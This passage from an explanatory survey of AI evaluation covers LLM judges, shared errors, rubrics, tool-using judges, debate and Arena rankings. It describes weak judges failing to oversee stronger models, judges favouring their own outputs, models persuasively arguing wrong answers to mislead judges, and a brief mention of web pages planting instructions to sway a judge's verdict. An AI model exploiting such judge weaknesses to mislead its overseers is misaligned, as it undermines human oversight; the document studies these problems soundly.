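MT-Bench is a fairer test because GPT-4 read two answers and chose between them. The saving came close to a factor of two for some of the six models but never reached it. This fits the reported agreement rate of 85%. If a model wins half of its comparisons and errors are spread evenly, that rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 and a saving of 1.96. By the same arithmetic, a second human grader with 81% agreement would give a saving of only 1.6. Disagreement among the human graders therefore probably explains part of the limit on MT-Bench.

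Halving the number of labels is still useful when each takes a specialist an hour. But an evaluator who needed 1,000 expert labels will need at least 500, though she may have hoped to need only 50.

### Later statistical corrections

Researchers have since tried dropping some of the theorem's conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. It starts from an older idea in medical testing. If a judge flags 90% of a model's failures, 10% of its good answers and 26% of all its answers, the true failure rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.

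A small labelled set gives only rough estimates of the 90% and the 10%. Shen and colleagues use the labels to set a plausible range for each rate, then look for the combination of rates within those ranges that best fits all the data. Restricting the rates makes the result vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if a range misses the true rate.

The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with rival methods. When the answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, it fell by up to about 30% compared with the best rival. A 30% reduction has about the same effect as having roughly 1.4 times as many labels. These are the best results, mostly from very small labelled sets, so giving up unbiasedness seems to help without changing the overall conclusion.

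Many researchers don't correct for their judges' errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates researchers checking that a judge agrees well with people and then running ordinary significance tests on its scores. They get too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. In one example, a real judge's agreement with people counted as "substantial" on the usual scale, but using its scores without a correction would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

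Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when r² is below 0.2. These thresholds correspond to savings factors of 1.67 and 1.25. Under Dorner and colleagues' conditions, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so a judge grading a better model can clear the 0.4 threshold only narrowly.

### Mistakes that judges and models share

The reversal happens because model A gets credit for making the same mistakes as the judge. A model that grades its own answers is the extreme case, since it is likely to mark its own errors as correct. Huyen reports that in the 2023 MT-Bench experiments, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Her explanation is that whatever makes a model likely to write an answer also makes it likely to score that answer highly.

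Many leaderboards deal with this by leaving the judge out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough. The study used nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model answered each question twice, once with answer options and once without. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

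Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone, much as Cohen's kappa does, so their measure is high only when two models tend to make the same mistakes.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

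Some of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The correlation was mostly weaker for larger judges but remained significant for all of them. The researchers also found that popular models made more similar mistakes as the models improved. If that has continued, a developer with a new leading model will have more trouble finding a judge that doesn't share the model's blind spots.

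### Panels of judges

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can be more accurate than relying on one, but only if they don't always make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

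Real panels can be close to the second case. In the study of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, Yang, Hou and Yang also asked the same model several times and measured the correlation between its errors from one vote to the next, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. A formula that accounts for this correlation predicted the panels' accuracy to within 2 percentage points. For three judges that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives a majority-vote accuracy of 80.5%.

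Their most striking example is less convincing. The smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If votes are independent, a judge that is usually wrong should get worse with more of them, and this one would have fallen to about 43% with five. The figures do show that the votes were not independent, but independent votes would not have made this judge more accurate.

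Mixing models from different families should make their errors less alike. In Yang, Hou and Yang's tests, such panels also did worse than independent judges would have done, though every judge received the same prompt. Results in law are more encouraging. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models to mark German exam scripts raised agreement with experts by up to 0.15 over the best single model. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

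That improvement appeared when the models had the full grading materials. With a reference solution to compare against, the judges may differ mostly in how strictly they mark, and those differences average out. *GPBam* takes the median of three judges from different developers for this reason, though a median can't remove a mistake that all three make.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The factor-of-two limit applies when judging is about as hard as doing the task. Judging is often much easier, as with Cole's factors. Huyen's example is that anyone can have an opinion about a song, including people who could not write one. A reader who finds a false step in a proof has shown that the proof fails, even if she could not have written a correct one. A judge also starts with a finished answer, which the model did not have, and can check its steps one by one.

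Practice seems to support this. Huyen says that many teams already successfully use weaker, cheaper models to evaluate stronger ones, although she gives no figures. If the argument holds, people could also evaluate systems more capable than themselves.

Dorner and colleagues accept that when evaluation is substantially easier than the task, a judge can agree with the truth more often than the model is right. The fifth condition then fails, and savings above a factor of two become possible. But the other conditions still hold, so the 2/ε limit applies, and it requires a more accurate judge as models improve. A tenfold saving requires a judge that is wrong on at most 2% of answers if the model is right 90% of the time, and on at most 0.2% if the model is right 99% of the time.

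*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how judging depends on the abilities of both the solver and the judge. Fifteen models solved problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then marked one another's solutions without an answer key. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at marking too. This relationship was clearest on problems of medium difficulty and weaker on very easy or very hard ones. On those, a strong judge such as GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

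More importantly for this question, judges missed many more of the mistakes when a stronger model had made them. A judge's rate of agreement with the truth can hide this. As a model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer will be right more often.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge improves a model's accuracy. The model keeps answering a question until the judge accepts an answer. The judge's contribution is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share the model gets right without the judge. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the judge has added 15 percentage points.

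Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, judges helped least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from models in another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. The researchers suspect that recent reasoning models gain little from checking their answers again because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1–2% of Llama 3's. Judges helped most in mathematics and logic, where a step can be checked on its own.

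Factual claims are harder to grade, since a judge can't check a date by reasoning about it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers taught models invented facts, so that they could control how much each model had seen. The models were better at recognising true statements than at producing them, but this advantage was reliable only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. The paper also mentions earlier work that found no such advantage on a set of real factual questions. A weaker judge may therefore be able to follow a stronger model's algebra but not tell whether the theorem it cites exists.

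Cheap judges can also look better than they are. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares their scores with those of GPT-5.2. For GPT-5-mini, which costs a seventh as much, the correlation was 0.84 over all answers but only 0.54 among answers to the same request. Much of the overall agreement must therefore come from telling easy requests from hard ones. When GPT-5-mini picked the best of several answers, it achieved 52% of the possible improvement over a random choice. GPT-4.1-nano, which costs a thirty-fifth as much as GPT-5.2, achieved 2%.

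At the overall correlation of 0.84, the saving in estimating a system's average score would be 3.4, well above two. This is the best evidence here for using a weaker judge, but it depends on GPT-5.2's scores being correct. GPT-5-mini, from the same company, may well share some of GPT-5.2's mistakes, in which case the true saving is smaller.

Zhou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions with known answers, but that meant testing easier material and older models. The only proprietary model Zhou and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Their results show that a weaker judge's usefulness depends on the subject and on how closely the judge resembles the model it grades. No one has tested how well such a judge would grade a research proof by GPT-6 Astra, and doing so would require experts who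 can tell which proofs are right.

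## What helps a weaker grader judge a stronger system?

Outside help can make grading easier, which may let a weaker grader exceed Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit. The grader might have an official solution, a search engine, or a specialist who can at least rule out one possible answer. Much of this help depends on people who know something the grader doesn't, and it becomes scarcer as AI systems overtake those people.

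### Rubrics and official answers

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria and points that a grader uses to mark an answer. A chemistry rubric might give one point for the right equation, one for the working and two for the result. The grader then only has to check whether each item is there, which may take less skill than deciding how good the answer is.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how far such guidance can replace skill. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. All six configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then graded every set of answers three times. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already extracted the official answers and marking criteria, where these existed, from the published exam papers.

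Extra effort raised the average score of Luna's answers from 79% to 93% of full marks but did not improve Sonnet's. When the same models graded answers, extra effort changed the average mark by less than one percentage point. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between the judges accounted for 0.2%. Sol and Claude Opus 5, both far more capable models, gave nearly the same marks as the cheap judges.

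Judges can agree and all be wrong, so Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet always got zero and the official answers averaged 99%, so the judges could recognise both extremes. But no human examiner marked the models' answers, so nobody knows whether the marks in between were right.

Lin then removed parts of the guidance for twelve of the questions and measured the share of variation in marks that came from real differences between answers. A share of 1 means that it makes no difference who grades. The share was 0.880 with the official answers and the criteria, 0.888 with the official answers alone, and 0.628 with neither. Without the official answers, the judges also became more generous, though more reasoning effort brought their marks closer to those they had given with full guidance. They still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics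 question that they could solve themselves, but on questions that they could check only against the official answer, the differences between marks shrank to about a third.

Despite the study's title, the grader succeeded mostly because it had an answer key. A cheap model can compare an answer with a correct one, as GPT-4 could in 2023 when Zheng and colleagues gave it reference solutions, but someone has to supply the correct answer.

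Eight of the 24 questions, mostly essays, had no official answer. The judges gave all six configurations' essays nearly the same marks, even with a detailed list of criteria. The essays may have been equally good, but other studies suggest that some judges can't apply writing criteria well. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a weak judge with a rubric could not tell expert human writing from a model's in any of the three kinds of writing tested. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five AI judges scored writing on six criteria. On cohesion, the best judge gave the same score as the label 45% of the time, about as often as human raters did. On grammar, the best judge matched the label 19% of the time, compared with 50% for the raters.

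### Who can write the rubric

When there is no official answer, a model can try to decide what a good one would contain. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a simple method in which the judge first reads only the user's request, sketches what a strong answer would need, and turns the sketch into four to seven questions that it can check separately. It then uses these questions to compare two answers. If the judge doesn't know what a strong answer needs, its questions will miss the same things it would have missed without them.

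*RubricBench* (2026) found that AI judges choose the better of two answers less accurately with their own rubrics than with rubrics written by people, and that extra computing time does not close the gap. The gap also appears in the studies cited by *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), where the models wrote their rubrics without seeing a reference solution. Nobody yet knows whether experts could fix model-written legal rubrics at an acceptable cost.

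Another approach is to have experts set the standard once and let an AI judge apply it many times. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this. It interviews senior specialists about real AI outputs, writes their reasoning into explicit standards, and has a largely separate group of experts label examples. Engineers then adjust the judge to reproduce those labels as closely as possible.

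Forum AI tried this on AI answers about the news. The company, which was evaluating its own product, reports that its judge beat frontier models that lacked this preparation on every measure of source quality. On neutrality, the judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure that drops when a judge misses cases or flags the wrong ones. Two experts agreed at 0.72 on a different measure, which corrects for chance, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether the judge is as reliable as an expert.

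A judge can learn from examples as well as from written standards. In a small test in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), judges checked 60 AI responses for leaks of private information. Their average agreement with the researchers' labels, measured by kappa, rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when they saw human comments on another response to the same request, and to 0.59 when they also saw comments on the response they were judging.

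Experts can still write some rubrics after a system has surpassed them. A doctor can require that a treatment plan account for drug interactions even if the system writes better plans than she does. But a grader who follows her rubric can give credit only for qualities she thought of, and a better system may succeed in ways she did not foresee.

### Judges that look for evidence

An ordinary AI judge reads an answer and relies on what it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence before they decide. If an answer recommends a drug dosage, the judge can look up the current prescribing information. To check an AI agent's repair to a program, the judge can run the program. Some judges follow a fixed series of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result. Code execution and web search are among the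 most common tools.

The benefits of tools and repeated checking vary by benchmark and by judge. You et al. compared five judges that use tools or several rounds of checking with three that only reason about the text. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors in answers of varying style, a judge that runs code scored 83.7%, while the best text-only judge scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, the code-running judge scored 66.7% and a text-only judge scored 67.7%. The other four judges that use tools or repeated checking scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench, about the same as random guessing.

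The comparison involves different underlying models, most of them small, so it can't isolate the effect of the tools. The benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of answers, which a judge can often compare without seeking outside evidence. You et al. therefore call for benchmarks that test how well judges gather evidence.

A judge with tools does not always use them well. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o did no better, and sometimes worse, when it could search the web and run code through OpenAI's standard interface. A purpose-built system improved some judgments, but it barely helped with short factual claims and lowered agreement on some coding tasks. The researchers suspect that the code-running step introduced errors.

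A judge that searches the web can check the wrong claim or misread what it finds, and its list of searches may make a bad verdict look well supported. It can also open a page containing instructions meant to change its verdict. Its main limit in judging stronger systems is that it can only find evidence that already exists. For example, it can discover that a cited theorem is fictitious, but it cannot determine by searching whether a new argument is sound.

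### Answers to questions that nobody has solved

*UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) tested AI judges on questions with no known answers. It drew 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. All 500 were at least two years old and had attracted plenty of interest. Most concern science and mathematics, but some ask about history or the title of a half-remembered science-fiction novel.

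AI models attempted the questions, and AI *validators* screened the answers in three stages:

1. A model reads the answer, infers what question it would fit, and compares that with the real question.
2. The model looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It decides whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each check runs three times, and a single rejection eliminates the answer.

Of the 500 questions, 144 had at least one answer that passed the validators. People checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed correct answers to 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist, which the validators missed because they did not search the web.

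The people who checked the answers found it easier to show that an answer was wrong than that it was right, so the share of correct answers may be higher among the 53 unchecked questions. If all 53 answers are correct, the total is 63 of 144, or 44%. If none are, it is 7%. Either way, the validators approved wrong answers to most of the questions.

The validators had looked somewhat better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, where 31% of the answers they passed were right. The published percentages correspond to about 496 answers, 64 of them right, with the validators passing 22 of the right answers and 49 of the 432 wrong ones. They rejected 89% of the wrong answers, but there were nearly seven wrong answers for every right one, so most of the answers they passed were still wrong.

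Unsolved questions should make this worse. If only 15 of 500 answers were right and the validators made errors at the same rates, they would pass about 5 right answers and 55 wrong ones. Then 9% of the passes would be right, close to the 11% that people confirmed. So the validators could do this poorly on unsolved questions without having become less accurate.

Making the validators stricter did not reliably help. When they repeated each check five times instead of three, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 31% to 26%, and they also accepted fewer of the correct answers. The best version combined two models and raised the share to 40%, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

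Pass counts are also a poor guide to which model is best. OpenAI's o3-pro had 75 answers that passed and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 25, but people confirmed 4 of the 46 o3-pro answers they checked and 3 of the 10 from Gemini. These samples are small and skewed, but they don't suggest that o3-pro was three times as good. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models came first under at least one validator. Nie and colleagues therefore use the validators only to decide which answers people should check, and rank models by the answers that people confirm. This saves reviewers a lot of reading, but it also discards many right answers.

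### What a specialist can rule out

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from this kind of partial knowledge.

Suppose each question has K options, one of them right, and an expert rules out one wrong option. Call the system's accuracy A. When the system is right, it can't have picked the option that the expert ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. If the expert's option was drawn at random from those, the chance that the two match is 1/(K − 1). The share of all questions on which the system picks the ruled-out option, m, is therefore

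m = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1) × m

If a system picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time on four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Multiplying by three accounts for errors on the two other wrong options in each question, which nobody ruled out.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right answer, so the evaluator needs more questions. For the same precision, she needs

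1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues ran into this when they tested a model on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The model was right only about a fifth of the time, and estimates from ruled-out options alone varied widely. Combining them with a few fully labelled questions gave steadier results.

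The formula fails if the experts choose which option to rule out. They will probably choose the most obviously wrong one, which a good system will also avoid. Suppose a system is right on 70% of four-option questions and never picks the obviously wrong option. Then m is 0 and the estimate is 100%. If the experts instead always rule out the most tempting wrong option, and the system picks that option every time it makes a mistake, m is 0.30 and the estimate is 10%.

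Yin and colleagues avoid this by having the evaluator choose a specialist at random and ask her only whether the answer lies in her field. The evaluator learns the full answer if she says yes, and one randomly chosen wrong option if she says no.

The specialist also has to be right. The formula multiplies any error in m by K − 1. With four options, if specialists wrongly rule out the correct answer on 2% of questions and the system gets those questions right, its estimated accuracy falls by nearly 6 points. The fraud analysts' labels had the same problem on a smaller scale. The experiments don't show how often real specialists make such mistakes, because the researchers generated the ruled-out options from known answers.

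The method also needs a fixed list of options that includes the right one. Some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a large computer system fails, for example, the options can be the system's parts, and the engineers responsible for each part can say whether it is at fault. It is hard to see how to do this for an essay.

### Contradictions

A grader without expert knowledge can still catch some errors by looking for answers that cannot all be right, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess program gave opposing evaluations to two equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI system that decided on bail granted it to a defendant only after the researchers had added a felony to his record.

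A grader can run these checks without knowing the right answer. For example, without knowing who will hold the 100 metres record in ten years, a grader can tell that the record time can't go up. The checks also work on systems that are better than any person, such as chess programs. The bail example does assume that a worse criminal record should never help a defendant, but few people would dispute that.

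If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If an evaluator asks 100 separate pairs of questions and finds 8 contradictions, at least 8 of the 200 answers are wrong. The true number could be far higher, because the answers in a consistent pair can both be wrong.

Passing these checks therefore proves little. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance will always pass a test of whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A chess program that calls every position equal will never contradict itself about equivalent positions. Training a system to pass such checks might only teach it to make its mistakes consistently.

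### Help from the stronger model

A stronger system can also help people judge its own work. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an AI model that knew more than they did but was sometimes wrong. The people did better with the model than either did alone, so they must have accepted some of its good advice and rejected some of its bad advice. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers.

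A model can argue well for a wrong answer and mislead a weaker judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and the weaker judge decides which model is right. Debate should help if a false argument contains a flaw that the judge would miss alone but can recognise once the opponent points it out.

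Recent experiments have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. But if each debate had two sides, random guessing would have been right half the time. On related topics, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but its own statistical test does not support a real difference.

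Despite the paper's title, one of the AI judges, GPT-5.2, also improved in at least one version of the experiment, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly misses statistical significance. Both models started with far more accurate beliefs than the people did, so a debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

A weak judge may find cooperation between models easier to follow than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a conclusion together. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The researchers suggest that the conflict in a debate informs strong judges but confuses weak ones. These figures come from a single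 pair of advising models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Two cooperating models that share a mistake can also agree on it, a risk that debate is meant to reduce.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a situation closer to ordinary grading. A weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decides whether the answer deserves a reward. The paper reports that debate helps. It also describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. At the same gap in strength, the supervisor succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

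## How are systems ranked by comparing their answers?

Comparative evaluation ranks systems by asking graders which system's answer they prefer. The best-known example is Arena, a website where anyone can vote on AI models' answers.

### One vote on Arena

A visitor to the Chatbot Arena site types any request. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, without the models' names. She votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. If she can't decide, she can continue the conversation with both models before voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for a comparison because it is hard to hold so many different people to one scoring standard.

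The site reveals the models' names after the vote and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter did not yet know the names. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company was also discarding about 10% of votes because the user's request repeated a very common one, and fewer than 4% because the user had tried to make a model reveal its identity.

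Researchers at LMSYS, many of them from the University of California, Berkeley, started the site as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026 (TechCentral, 2026). The company sells evaluations to businesses and AI developers. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had voted, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

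### From votes to ratings

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such votes into one strength rating per system. It assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one system beats the other. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, the chance that system A beats system B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

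where R_A and R_B are the two ratings.

| A's lead in points | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In early July 2026, Arena's main chatbot ranking covered 369 models and 7.15 million votes, according to TechCentral. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 1,509, and the top ten were within about 30 points of each other, so the leader would be expected to beat the tenth model only about 54% of the time. By 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 26 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in tenth place. OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen, although the list included GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Arena's ranking reflects which answers voters prefer, and few voters ask for research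 mathematics.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate the same, and if all the models improved equally, none of the ratings would have to change. Ratings from separate rankings are therefore not comparable. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon also led Arena's separate ranking for software requests (2026) by one point, with 1,549, but that doesn't show that it is better at software than at other things.

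### A ranking of three systems

Suppose three systems meet in pairs and voters compare each pair 100 times:

| Match | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 75 | 25 |

A wins 135 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 65. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the ratings at which each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

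We can set B's rating at 1,000. B won exactly half of its comparisons, so A must be as far above B as C is below it. If that distance is 86 points, the formula gives A a 62.1% chance of beating B and a 72.9% chance of beating C. A's expected total is then 135 wins in 200 comparisons, which matches the votes. The ratings are therefore 1,086 for A, 1,000 for B and 914 for C.

With only one number per system, these ratings can only approximate the actual match results, in which A won 60% against B and 75% against C. In an extreme case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. All three systems then get the same rating, and the model wrongly predicts an even split in every match.

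The model can also rank systems that have never been compared directly. Without the match between A and C, A would be 70 points above B, and B 70 above C. The formula would then predict that A beats C 69% of the time. This estimate is reasonable, but it is 6 percentage points below the 75% that A received from voters in the direct comparison.

A ranking also needs a rule for counting ties. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, so if system A wins 50 comparisons against system B, loses 30 and ties 20, the result is 60 to 40.

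### Why Arena stopped using Elo updates

People often call Arena's ratings "Elo ratings", but Arena now borrows only the scale. In the original Elo system, a player's rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much a single game counts. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. B's win is then slightly unexpected, so it earns 17.5 points and B finishes three points ahead. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead.

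Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for people, who improve and decline. Most AI models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. Arena first used Elo updates, but the ratings varied considerably. Its developers tried averaging over 1,000 random orders of the same votes, then switched in December 2023 to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

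The new method assumes that a model doesn't change, which isn't always true of models that companies run on their own servers. LMSYS therefore began to rate versions of a model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 1,201 and the June version 1,152, so the older one would win about 57% of the time. LMSYS did not know whether voters preferred the older version, because the voters and their requests might have changed over the summer and that version had not been compared with the newest models.

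### How certain a rank is

If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 50% to 70%. On the Elo scale, A could be 3 to 144 points ahead. With 6,000 wins in 10,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to 64 to 77 points. A 30-point lead exceeds the margin of error after roughly 520 direct comparisons, but a seven-point lead, like Gemini 4 Carbon's, needs about 9,500. In a full ranking, each model's comparisons with other opponents also help to separate the two.

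Arena rates many models at once, and it used to estimate the uncertainty in their ratings by *bootstrapping*. This method draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with some votes repeated and others left out, and recalculates the ratings. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the ratings depend on chance. In July 2025 Arena replaced bootstrapping with a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals much faster. It has published the code, so outsiders can calculate the ratings and intervals from the votes it releases.

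Arena then converts the intervals into ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. For three invented models:

| Model | Interval for its rating | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,510 to 1,530 | 1 to 2 |
| Y | 1,500 to 1,516 | 1 to 3 |
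| Z | 1,490 to 1,504 | 2 to 3 |

Arena calls two models tied if their possible ranks overlap. X and Z are tied under that rule because either could be second, even though X's whole rating interval lies above Z's. Rating intervals are therefore a better guide to whether two models differ.

If each of 427 models has a 95% interval, about 21 of the intervals will miss the true rating by chance. Chiang and colleagues therefore calculated ranks from wider intervals that are meant to contain all the true ratings at once.

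Frequently checking a ranking as it changes also makes a false result more likely, because each check is another chance to see one. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering the same benchmark questions and checked the ranking 200 times as the results came in. The standard methods they used should be wrong in at most 5% of evaluations, but at least one check gave a false result in 30% to 51% of the simulated evaluations.

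In their method, an imaginary gambler bets repeatedly, for each pair of models, that one will outscore the other. The method rules out a possible ranking only when the bets against it have, on average, multiplied the gambler's money by 20. If the ranking is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the results. Every model must answer the same questions, so the method doesn't apply to Arena's votes, but Khosravi and Huo cite a related one that does.

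All of these intervals reflect only chance variation in which votes came in. They don't show how the ranking would change if different people voted or asked for different things.

### Choosing which models meet

Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, which would have about 100 votes each if the votes were spread evenly. Many pairs can never be matched directly because one model left the site before the other arrived. The Bradley-Terry model can still compare them through shared opponents, as it did with A and C.

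Chiang and colleagues chose pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about the pair's win rate. Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as an equally unpredictable pair with 1,000. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate the win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings equally well. The rule therefore saves few votes if only the ranking is needed.

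Uneven pairing could distort the ratings, since pairs that appear often would count for more. Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to votes on more frequent pairs. The correction widened the intervals and produced more ties.

In March 2026 Arena also began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models, and it has counted those votes since May. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each effect. For example, if the left-hand answer won 52% of comparisons between equal models, the formula would attribute 14 points to the position rather than to the model.

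### AI voters and A/B tests

EQ-Bench Creative Writing ranks systems partly by having an AI judge compare their answers to 32 writing prompts. TechCentral reports that in July 2026 it rated Claude Fable 5 at 2,192 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 2,179. An AI judge can compare every pair of systems on the same prompts, while Arena relies on whatever its visitors ask. But if the judge consistently prefers one system's style, collecting more of its votes narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias in the rating.

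Comparative evaluation differs from A/B testing, although both involve two systems. An Arena voter sees both systems' answers and decides which is better, while each customer in an A/B test uses only one system and doesn't have to judge it. A shop can learn from an A/B test that a new system raises sales by 3%, but a rating shows only how often voters prefer the system to its rivals.

### Questions in place of opponents

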